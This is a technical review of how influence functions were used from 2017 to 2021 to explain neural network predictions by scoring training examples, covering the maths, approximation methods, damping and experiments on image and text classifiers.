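# Early uses of influence functions to explain neural network predictions, 2017 to 2021

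## What an influence score says about a prediction

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted for slightly more or less during training. From 2017, researchers used influence functions to explain individual predictions of image and text classifiers. If a classifier labels a photograph "fish", for instance, the technique gives every training image a score, which is large and positive if the image did much to push the model toward that label and negative if it pushed the model away from it. Most other explanation methods of the time took the trained model as given and analyzed the photograph itself. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of the input to which the prediction is most sensitive.

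In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang retrained the last layer of Inception v3, an image-recognition network, to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They then chose a photograph of a fish that the network classified correctly and asked which of the 1,800 training photographs were responsible for that prediction.

Statisticians including Louis Jaeckel, Frank Hampel and Dennis Cook developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to find single observations that distort a fitted model. One outlier can move a least-squares regression line arbitrarily far, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. The data sets were tiny by later standards. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang applied the method to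 the loss of modern classifiers on a single test input, which turned a check on regression data into a way of explaining predictions.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each label. The loss on an example measures how badly that output fits the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the photograph shows a fish, a model that gives "fish" a probability of 90 percent has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 50 percent has a loss of about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible.

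The loss gradient of an example, written g, gives how fast, and in which direction, the loss on that example changes as each parameter increases. The negative gradient, −g, points towards parameter values that would fit the example better. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the training images sum to zero, though almost none of them is zero individually.

The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each parameter direction around the minimum. When one photograph is removed from the training set, the gradients of the remaining examples no longer cancel at the old minimum, so the minimum moves. For a gradient of a given size, it moves farther in directions where the loss curves less.

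### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures what a training photograph contributed by removing it, training the model again, and checking how the loss on the test photograph changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing one example generally has little effect on the model as a whole, but that some examples can still matter far more than others for a particular test input.

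Measuring the effect of removing each of n training examples takes n + 1 trained models, or 1,801 for the dog and fish photographs, and Koh and Liang call the procedure "prohibitively slow". Neural networks need even more models because training starts from random parameters and runs through the data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore give somewhat different models, and this difference can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd put the number of models needed for a single example at roughly one over the square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many models for each photograph.

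### The influence score

Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the one model that already exists. The influence score of training example i on a test input is

**g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i**

where g_i is the loss gradient of the training example, H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and g_test is the loss gradient of the test input. The result is a single number. It is the rate at which the loss on the test input falls as the training example gains weight.

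The rightmost term, g_i, is the pull of the training example on the parameters. H⁻¹ turns that pull into a movement of the parameters, which is large in flat directions and small in steep ones. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training points. If moving the parameters would spoil the fit on many other examples, the movement stays small. g_test converts the movement into a change of loss on the fish photograph. A training image can shift the parameters a good deal and still score near zero if the shift is in directions that don't affect that loss.

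Koh and Liang checked that both g_i and H⁻¹ are necessary on a simpler task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s with logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the pixel values. There one can write the score out in full:

**y_test · y_i · q_test · q_i · (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x_i)**

Here x stands for the pixel values, y for the label (+1 or −1), and q for the probability the model gives to the *wrong* label. A training image that the model gets right with 99 percent confidence has a factor q_i of 0.01, while one that it gets right with 60 percent confidence has a factor of 0.4, forty times as large. This is why high-loss examples, which the model fits badly, tend to rank highest. When Koh and Liang left the factor out, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well.

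Leaving out H⁻¹ made every training 7 come out as helpful to a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the plain product of two images. With H⁻¹ included, many of the training 7s were harmful to the test 7. They were written so differently that learning from them made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. A nearest-neighbour search can't detect this effect because it measures only how similar two pictures are.

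The factor q_test is the same for every training image, so it changes the size of their scores but not their ranking. If the model classifies a test image with near certainty, all the scores for that test image are small. Comparing raw scores for two test inputs is therefore an unreliable way to tell which prediction depends more on the training data.

Dividing a photograph's score by n, the number of training photographs, gives the predicted change in test loss if the model were retrained without it. If one of the 1,800 photographs has a score of +18, removing it should raise the test loss by about 0.01. For a fish that the model had labelled "fish" with 90 percent probability, the probability would drop to about 89 percent and the label would stay the same. A photograph can therefore rank high because the others mattered less, even if the label did not depend on it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues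 (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, add that the estimate is symmetric, so adding a second copy of the photograph should lower the loss by the same 0.01.

If the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at the minimum, their influence scores for any given test input also sum to zero. Even a correct and confident prediction therefore has harmful training examples, and finding some is not evidence of a problem.

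Each influence score covers a single training example. Ten nearly identical pictures of a clownfish may each score low because the other nine make up for whichever one is missing, even though the model would do much worse if all ten were removed. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a coherent group of examples is generally larger than the sum of their individual effects.

### Which sign means helpful

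From here on, a positive score marks a helpful training example, meaning that giving it more weight lowers the loss on the test input. A negative score marks a harmful example, for which more weight raises the loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) uses this convention, but conventions vary between papers, so readers have to check each one.

Koh and Liang define influence as the rate at which the test loss rises with the weight of a training example, which puts a minus sign in front of their formula. A positive value therefore means that the example is harmful. When they present the fish images, however, they plot the negative of this quantity, so the helpful images appear at the top. A later review, Zhu and Cangelosi's *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), keeps their formula and states that positive means harmful. The minus sign has also caused at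 least one mistake. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) uses the same formula but describes the value divided by n as the change in test loss from removing the example, which has the opposite sign under Koh and Liang's definition.

A second difference, in the label used to compute the loss, changes what a score means. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) treat positive scores as supportive and compute the loss for the label that the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. Koh and Liang use the label that comes with the test example. The two labels are the same when the prediction is correct. But if a two-class model classifies a fish as a dog, a training image that pushed the model towards "dog" is supportive in Han and colleagues' sense and harmful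 in Koh and Liang's. Han and colleagues' choice is therefore suited to explaining why the model made a prediction, and Koh and Liang's to finding what caused an error.

### Two assumptions that neural networks violate

The formula approximates leave-one-out retraining. Its derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss, and that this loss is strictly convex and smooth enough to have second derivatives. Strictly convex means, roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Convexity guarantees that "the model trained without this photograph" refers to one definite model. In the derivation, the Hessian is then also positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so the Hessian has an inverse.

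Neural networks violate both assumptions, that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain that when a network has more parameters than training examples, its loss has many lowest points, and the one training reaches depends on where it started. Retraining from a fresh start may therefore end at a different point for reasons unrelated to the missing example. People also stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. One of Koh and Liang's test networks had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If one removes an example from such a network's training data and continues training, much of the change comes from the extra training.

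Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and where there are many minima it may be flat in others, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the classical formula as undefined for modern networks for this reason. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian, enough to make it invertible. The formula then gives a score, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the score matches the effect of retraining. Han and colleagues acknowledge this for BERT, the language model they studied. The accuracy of the scores therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are mixed. Koh and Liang found a close match on a small network, while Basu and colleagues found frequent errors on deeper ones.

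Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of their dog-and-fish classifier. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, and logistic regression has a convex loss, so the theory of influence functions fits this demonstration much better than it fits a network trained end to end.

### Explaining, debugging and cleaning

The criteria for a good influence score depend on its purpose. Koh and Liang's training set contained one photograph that shows both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence in that photograph's label was 77 percent, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90 percent. Such an image has a high loss, so it tends to have a large influence on predictions.

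This picture is a poor answer for an end user who wants to know why the model called a photograph "fish". Barshan and colleagues argue that unusual or misclassified examples do not inspire confidence in a model, especially when the same few are used to explain quite different inputs. A typical fish that resembles the one in question would satisfy the user better. But if the odd photograph did influence the prediction, an explanation that omits it is more pleasant but less faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the prediction.

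A developer debugging the model has the opposite preference. She starts from a wrong prediction and wants the training examples that drove it, even if they look strange, since the strange ones may well be the fault she is looking for. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss examples can be exactly what a developer needs in this case.

Someone cleaning the data has no particular prediction in mind and may not have any test inputs. They must choose which of thousands of training examples to check first, because nobody can check every label by hand. For this, Koh and Liang used self-influence, the score of a training example on its own loss. It is large when the model's fit to an example depends heavily on having that example in the training set. This is often true of a mislabelled photograph, since few other photographs support its label.

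## Computing influence scores for a neural classifier

The inverse Hessian is the hardest factor to compute in g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i. The other two factors are loss gradients, which any program that trains a network already computes. For n training examples and p parameters, Koh and Liang estimate that forming H takes about np² operations and inverting it takes another p³. Barshan and colleagues used a network with only 24,234 parameters for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, but its Hessian still has 587 million entries.

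Koh and Liang avoid forming H or its inverse at all. For each test input they compute a single vector,

**s_test = H⁻¹ g_test**

which has one entry per parameter. Because H is symmetric, the score of training example i is the dot product s_test · g_i. The hard problem therefore comes up once per test input, and each training example costs only one gradient and one dot product. Before solving for s_test, a researcher has to decide which loss to explain, which parameters to include and which training examples to score.

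### Loss, parameters and training examples

The test loss can use either the true label or the predicted one. This choice affects only g_test, because the training gradients and the Hessian use the labels in the training set. Han and colleagues released a script with their study of BERT, *run_influence.sh*, in which a single option switches to the predicted label. They also standardize the scores for each test input, so a score of 3 is three standard deviations above the mean for the training examples and no longer translates directly into a change in loss.

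Since the score is linear in g_test, one can also average the gradients of several test inputs and explain their average loss with one solve, which is convenient for a developer with a batch of similar errors. Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017), an independent implementation of Koh and Liang's method, averages gradients this way.

The training loss must have useful second derivatives, which some losses lack. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − s), consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. Its second derivative is zero on both lines, so it does not indicate how close a training example is to the corner. Koh and Liang found that scores computed with the hinge loss considerably overestimated the effect of removing an example. They kept the trained weights but recomputed the scores with a smooth version of the loss, t · log(1 + exp((1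 − s)/t)), which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, the estimates came close to the results of retraining. Many neural networks contain units called ReLUs, which have similar corners, but the convolutional network on which Koh and Liang tested their method used a smooth function instead.

The choice of which parameters to include depends mostly on how much computation they require. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of Inception v3. Han and colleagues tuned the last 4 of BERT's 12 layers and the output layer, and froze the first 8. In both cases, the frozen layers were the same for every training example, so leaving them out of the score loses no information. Barshan and colleagues included all 24,234 parameters of their CIFAR-10 network. They also studied an LSTM network that reads a surname letter by letter and predicts its language of origin. It had too many parameters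 to include them all, so they computed scores from the last layer alone, treating the layers below as fixed. If a Russian surname in the training set helped those lower layers recognize a typical ending, its score leaves out that contribution.

Han and colleagues also reduced the training data. One of their two tasks was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The data set for this task has 393,000 sentence pairs, but they trained on only 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, which let them score every example used to tune the model. The model still reached 84.6 percent accuracy. Another option is to train on all the data and score only a preselected part, as FastIF later did with a nearest-neighbour search.

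### Conjugate gradients

Koh and Liang describe two ways to find s_test. Both rely on a technique that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 for multiplying the Hessian by a vector v without writing the Hessian down. One way to compute this product, Hv, is to take the dot product of the loss gradient with v and differentiate the result with respect to the parameters. For a single training example, this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

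Conjugate gradients turns the inversion into a minimization. The vector t that minimizes

**½ tᵀHt − g_testᵀt**

is s_test, because the slope of this expression, Ht − g_test, is zero exactly where Ht = g_test. The method starts from a guess and computes how far Ht still is from g_test. It moves in the direction of that error to the lowest point along the line. It then picks a new direction that does not undo the progress made along the earlier ones, and repeats.

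In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients needs at most p steps for a model with p parameters, and far fewer usually give a good approximation. But each step multiplies the full Hessian H by a vector t, which requires a pass through all n training examples. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction, or the expression being minimized has no minimum. Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, and for a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose Hessian they damped.

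### The stochastic recursion

For large data sets they preferred a method known as LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan developed LiSSA as an optimization algorithm, and influence functions use only one component of it. That component extends a familiar series for dividing by a number. If h lies between 0 and 1, then

**1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …**

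For h = 0.5 the first four terms add up to 1.875, and the exact answer is 2. The series also works for a matrix if its curvature lies between 0 and 1 in every direction. To get H⁻¹ g_test, one computes the sum step by step:

1. Set the estimate r to g_test.
2. Draw a training example at random and multiply its own Hessian by r.
3. Subtract that product from r, add g_test, and take the result as the new r.
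4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r settles down.
5. Run the whole procedure several times and average the results.

Each step uses the Hessian of one random example in place of H, the average Hessian over all examples. This makes each step noisy but introduces no bias, because the expected value of the single-example Hessian is H.

On the digits, Koh and Liang got accurate scores from 10 runs of 5,000 steps each. These runs took 50,000 products in total, fewer than the 55,000 needed for a single step of conjugate gradients on the same data. One run was enough to identify the most influential images, though the scores were noisier.

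### Scale, damping, depth and repeats

The series diverges if the curvature is too large. With h = 3, for example, its terms are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. To prevent this, one can divide the loss by a constant, called the scale, run the recursion, and divide the result by the same constant. For linear models with bounded inputs, one can calculate a safe scale. Otherwise, Koh and Liang recommend tuning it until the recursion converges. A large scale is safe but slow, because each step makes less progress.

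The terms of the series grow without limit in directions where the loss curves downwards, whatever the scale. Damping prevents this if its strength λ is larger than the steepest downward curvature. It has the same effect as adding a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. Koh and Liang show that when a network has not quite reached a minimum, unfinished training contributes approximately the same parameter shift whichever example one reweights, so it does not change the ranking.

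The recursion depth is the number of steps in each run, and the number of repeats is the number of runs averaged. Greater depth brings the estimate closer to the true sum. More repeats reduce the noise, as does drawing a small batch of examples at each step instead of a single example.

For BERT, *run_influence.sh* sets a damping of 0.003, a single run, batches of 8 examples and a depth of 0.25. *simple_influence*, part of the open-source language processing library AllenNLP, uses the settings of Han and colleagues as its defaults. According to its documentation, a depth of 0.25 means the number of steps is a quarter of the number of training examples, so 2,500 steps for 10,000 examples, and the scale is 10,000.

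Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to score all 10,000 training examples for a typical test input. At that rate, their 50 test sentences for sentiment and 30 for inference took more than 13 hours. Because the number of steps and the number of dot products both grow with the training set, using all 393,000 sentence pairs would have taken about six and a half hours per test input.

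The damping values in the early studies vary a good deal. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network, and Barshan and colleagues used 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.001 for the LSTM. Barshan and colleagues write that LiSSA worked well "after some tuning". These numbers are hard to compare, because the same setting can mean different things in different programs. Neosapience's code computes each new estimate as

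**g_test + (1 − d) · r − Hr/c**

where d is the damping and c the scale, and divides the final estimate by c. The code scales the Hessian down but leaves the damping at full size. If one works out where the estimate stops changing and applies the final division, the result is (H + c·d·I)⁻¹ g_test, where I is the identity matrix. The effective damping is therefore the product of the two settings. The code's defaults are a damping of 0.01 and a scale of 10,000, which makes an effective damping of 100. In the version of the recursion that Zhu and Cangelosi give, the scale applies to the Hessian and the damping together, so a damping of 0.01 stays 0.01.

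### How damping and early stopping change the score

A calculation for one direction of curvature shows how much these settings matter. If the loss has curvature h in that direction, the exact inverse Hessian multiplies the product of the test and training gradients by 1/h. Damping changes this factor to 1/(h + λ). If one instead stops an undamped recursion after t steps at scale c, the factor is

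**(1/h) · (1 − (1 − h/c)^(t+1))**

The table compares the exact factor with two others. The first is for an effective damping of 100, as in Neosapience's defaults. The second is for 2,500 undamped steps at a scale of 10,000, the depth and scale used in the BERT study.

| Curvature h | Exact factor | Damping of 100 | Stopped after 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.092 |
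| 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.25 |

Without damping, the inverse Hessian scales the flattest direction 10,000 times as much as the steepest. With a damping of 100, it scales the flattest direction only twice as much, so the score is little more than the dot product of the two gradients, g_test · g_i, divided by 100.

Damping can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the test gradient is 1 in a steep direction with curvature 100 and 1 in a flat direction with curvature 1. Training example A has a gradient of 3 in the steep direction only, and training example B has a gradient of 1 in the flat direction only. Their exact scores are 0.03 and 1, so B has far more influence. Adding a damping term of 100 to each curvature changes the scores to 0.015 and 0.0099, which puts A first. Leaving out the Hessian gives the same ranking.

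Early stopping has a milder effect. The factor is right in steep directions but can't exceed the number of steps divided by the scale, here 0.25. The recursion gives about the same factor in directions with a curvature well below 4, so their part of the score is again a scaled product of gradients. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this implicit damping. Its effect on the BERT scores depends on how much of the gradients lay in these flat directions. Experiments are needed to show whether the Hessian improves rankings in practice.

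### What has replaced the recursion

The recursion has to start again for every test input. Barshan and colleagues faced a harder computation in 2020, because their relative scores divide by a quantity that depends on H⁻¹ g_i or on the self-influence of example i. That quantity is different for every training example, so s_test can't be used to compute it. They computed it in advance with approximations based on K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. The first matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the second does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small ones have two million in total. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the approximation.

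EK-FAC refines this by keeping the directions of curvature from K-FAC and remeasuring the curvature along each one. To solve for s_test, it rotates g_test into those directions, divides each entry by the corresponding curvature plus the damping, and rotates the result back. This requires no iteration, and the same matrices can be reused for every test input. Both methods approximate the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a variant of H that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. This variant has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as the older estimators and orders of magnitude faster.

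Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC also has a much smaller error than the recursion on large models. Their derivation leaves out part of the error because it assumes that EK-FAC finds the true directions of curvature and is wrong only about the amount of curvature along them. According to *Better Training Data Attribution*, EK-FAC scores correlate only modestly with the results of retraining, and the method tends to perform poorly on convolutional networks. The paper's own method, ASTRA, returns to the recursion but uses EK-FAC to set the step size in each direction. ASTRA can therefore take large steps in flat directions, where the old recursion moves slowly because it uses a single scale for all directions. When ASTRA starts from zero, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and the later steps correct it.

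*Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, from the documentation of the current software library Bergson, lists K-FAC, EK-FAC and a simpler matrix built from products of gradients among the options. Users still have to choose the damping factor.

Other recent work avoids computing the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026), Kreer, Wu and colleagues sample many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and estimate influence from how the losses vary across them. When the loss is bowl-shaped, these samples spread farther in flat directions than in steep ones, so they carry the information that H⁻¹ would supply. The method scales to billions of parameters, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results in predicting the outcome of retraining. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2026) replaces H⁻¹ with the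 identity matrix, which leaves the plain product of gradients that very strong damping produces, and adds an ensemble strategy to improve the scores.

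## Explaining image classifications by training images

Koh and Liang used their dog and fish photographs to compare two classifiers that gave the same correct answer. One was Inception v3 with its last layer retrained. The rest of the network had already learned to recognize objects by training on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that also included the dog and fish photographs. This classifier classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly.

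The other was an older kind of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, applied to raw pixels. An RBF kernel defines the similarity of two photographs as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between their pixel values and γ is a constant. It equals 1 for identical photographs and falls quickly towards zero as d increases. To classify a new photograph, the SVM adds up the photograph's similarities to the training photographs, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other.

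Koh and Liang picked one test photograph of a fish that both classifiers got right. They computed the influence of all 1,800 training photographs on each classifier's prediction, using the smoothed hinge loss for the SVM, and plotted the scores against pixel distance from the test photograph.

### Same answer, different training images

For the SVM, a training photograph's influence shrank as its pixel distance from the test fish grew, and distant photographs had almost none. Among the closer ones, fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. Koh and Liang expected this, since the kernel depends only on pixel distance. The result is mainly a check that the scores make sense for a model whose workings are already known.

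Influence was much less related to pixel distance for Inception than for the SVM, and both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang looked at the two most helpful photographs for each classifier and concluded that Inception had picked up on the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the SVM had matched images superficially. Some of the most helpful photographs for Inception were of dogs, even though their features were very different from those of the test fish.

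Two models can therefore give a photograph the same label and still depend on different training images, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this. A developer might reasonably expect the SVM to do worse on a clownfish photographed against an unusual background, because the background changes most of the pixels.

A single test image cannot show how common this pattern is. Koh and Liang chose a photograph that both models classified correctly, so the comparison also gives no evidence about their errors. The two classifiers differ both in the features they use and in the method that turns features into a label. Training an SVM on Inception's features, or a logistic regression on pixels, would help to separate the effects of these differences. The learned features seem the more likely cause, but the experiment does not establish this.

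### How a dog can help to recognize a fish

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training images nearest to the test image. If all image vectors have the same norm, this is equivalent to ranking the training images by their dot product with the test image, x_test · x_i. Koh and Liang showed how influence differs from this ranking on the task of distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s.

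In logistic regression with weights θ, the loss on an image x with label y is log(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)). Its gradient is −y·q·x, where q is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The Hessian is the average of q(1 − q)·x xᵀ over the training images, plus a term for any penalty on large weights. Putting the gradients and the Hessian into the influence score gives the formula from the first section, y_test · y_i · q_test · q_i · (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x_i).

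Koh and Liang left out q_i and H⁻¹ one at a time, and also left out both, which reduces the score to a scaled version of the plain product. With both left out, the values differed greatly from the full score. These comparisons show how much each factor contributes to the score, but checking whether the full score is right requires a comparison with retraining.

One of the images that the plain product got wrong was a training 7 that harmed the test 7. An invented example with two-pixel images shows how this can happen. Let the test image have pixel values (1, 0.2) and the training image (0.2, 1), both with the label 7. Their plain product is 0.4, so the training image looks helpful. Suppose the two pixels usually have similar values in the rest of the training set, so that, up to a constant factor, H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Then H⁻¹x_i is (−1.67, 2.33), so giving the training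 image more weight raises the model's weight on the second pixel and lowers its weight on the first. The first pixel has the larger value in the test image, and x_testᵀH⁻¹x_i is −1.2, so the training image is harmful.

The same arithmetic explains why dog images can help the model classify a fish. In the Inception experiment, x is the vector of features that the fixed layers compute, and these features, like pixel values, are never negative. A dog and a fish have opposite labels, so the product of their labels is −1, and without H⁻¹ no dog image could help. With H⁻¹, a dog image helps whenever x_testᵀH⁻¹x_i is negative. If the training image in the example above were a dog and the test image a fish, the dog image would lower the weight on the second feature and raise the weight on the first, which the fish's classification depends on.

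Pixel distance is a weak baseline, though, because few people would expect a modern network to compare raw pixels. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, measured distance in the network's feature space instead. They trained ResNet-34 networks on three image collections and found that, for ordinary test images, the most helpful training images correlated strongly with the nearest neighbours. A search in feature space, which takes little computation, may therefore find many of the same images. The most harmful images always had a different label from the ordinary test image, so harmful images with the same label, like Koh and Liang's 7, may rarely be among the most harmful.

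The correlation was much weaker for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Cohen and colleagues built a detector based on this difference. On CIFAR-10, across six kinds of attack, the detector had a 95 to 99.96 percent chance of rating a random altered image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. For these altered images, at least, influence scores provided information that a list of neighbours alone would not have.

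Researchers still often judge influence scores by whether the top images resemble the test image. Zhu and Cangelosi, for example, point out that the most helpful training images for a photograph of a samosa show samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour. The resemblance makes the explanation easy to accept, but a nearest-neighbour search in feature space would probably return similar pictures. It also doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the model were trained without those images.

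### Altering the training and test images

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to attack the dog-and-fish network. They calculated which small change to a training photograph would most increase the loss on a given test photograph, made that change and retrained the last layer. They repeated this for 100 rounds, keeping the altered photograph visually indistinguishable from the original.

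Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs in this way flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, or 57 percent. Altering two flipped 77 percent, and altering ten flipped all but one. The pixel changes were less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In Inception's feature space, however, the altered photographs moved about as far as that average distance.

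The attack is better evidence than the single clownfish example because it covers 591 test photographs and involves retraining. It shows that influence functions can be used to find changes to training images that alter a prediction. But it tests the effect of editing a training image, while the explanations estimate the effect of changing the image's weight in training. Koh and Liang also recalculated the direction of the edits after each round, so the attack could succeed even if each estimate was only roughly right.

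In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) trained only the last layer of Inception v3 to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 training photographs. They then made imperceptible changes to 200 test photographs, designed to reduce the influence of the top three training images without changing the predicted label.

On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became even more confident in the correct label, sunflower, but the top training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Random noise of similar size reduced the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

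Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanations for two versions of an image can differ and both be correct, because the network itself responds differently to each version. The results therefore do not mean that the scores were wrong, but they do make the explanations much less useful to users. Someone who sees three sunflowers as the reason for a prediction will assume that they also explain the prediction for an identical-looking photograph, but they may not.

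### What a frozen network leaves out

Koh and Liang's Inception classifier was in effect a logistic regression on fixed features, so its scores cover only how the last layer learned to combine those features. If Inception has a feature that responds to orange and white stripes, the scores can show which photographs led the last layer to associate that feature with fish, but not which photographs the network learned to detect stripes from.

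The dog and fish photographs came from ImageNet, so Inception's original training may well have included some of them. Removing one of those photographs from the set of 1,800 would not undo its effect on the network's features. Ghorbani and colleagues chose flowers because the network had not previously been trained on those images.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured influence by retraining networks instead of using the Hessian formula. They trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70 percent of the training images. For any training image and test image, they could then compare how often networks trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly.

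Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The network also had to have memorized the training image, meaning that training on it made the network at least 25 points more likely to classify it correctly. They found 1,015 such pairs, most of them visually very similar. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 percent. A single training image is often a good explanation of the network's predictions on these test images, since 774 of them had only one such partner, but they make up less than 9 percent of the test set.

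Feldman and Zhang then repeated the experiment with frozen features. They trained one network on all the data, kept its features and trained only a new last layer on each random subset. This made training 720 times faster, but the number of memorized images dropped from 18,099 to 38. They still found 457 pairs above the influence threshold, though the two images in most of these pairs looked nothing alike. Leaving out 30 percent of the images when training the last layer reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while leaving them out when training the whole network reduced it by 3.6 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the features, before the last layer.

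*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended the influence score to both stages of training to trace predictions back to the images that shaped the features. An image from the first stage, called pretraining, shifts the features, which changes the test loss both directly and through the weights that the later layers learn from those features. The score adds these two effects and uses an inverse Hessian from each stage.

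In one experiment they pretrained a small network to tell birds from frogs, froze its features and trained the remaining layers on the other eight classes of CIFAR-10. They then removed individual pretraining images, repeated the training and compared the change in loss with the influence scores, finding a correlation of 0.62. A similar experiment with handwritten digits gave 0.47, which dropped to 0.17 when they replaced the Hessians with identity matrices. When they let the features change during the second stage, as often happens in practice, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.40.

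These correlations are for a pretraining image's total effect on the whole test set, which is easier to measure than its effect on one prediction. For single predictions, Chen and colleagues give only examples. They traced one error, a car labelled "cat", to a pretraining photograph of a bird, which they judged by eye to be of poor quality. Removing the most harmful 10 percent of pretraining images raised accuracy only from 58.15 to 58.36 percent. A later paper, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), adapts the method to language models by adding a term that keeps the final parameters close to the pretrained ones.

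## Choosing a score that does not favour outliers

Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images appeared among these results. The model gave the labels of these images an average probability of 17 percent, so it probably misclassified most of them. In one illustration, the same badly fitted training digit is the top explanation for a whole row of test images.

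To avoid such repeated explanations, Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, or RelatIF, which divides a training example's influence score by a measure of how much that example changes the model as a whole.

### Why one outlier tops many lists

Doubling the length of a training example's gradient g_i doubles its score g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i for every test input. In the logistic regression on 1s and 7s, the gradient is proportional to q_i, the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This probability can be tens of times as large for a badly fitted image as for a well-fitted one, so the well-fitted image can rank higher only if its value of x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x_i is large enough to compensate.

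Because q_i does not depend on the test image, the badly fitted image has this advantage on every list. It tends to rank near the top of lists where it is helpful and near the bottom where it is harmful.

The same thing happens in other models. A training example's update, H⁻¹g_i, is the change in the parameters per unit of weight added to that example, apart from the sign. The influence score is the product of the test gradient's length, the update's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The test gradient is the same for every training example, so an example with a very long update scores high unless its update is almost at right angles to that gradient.

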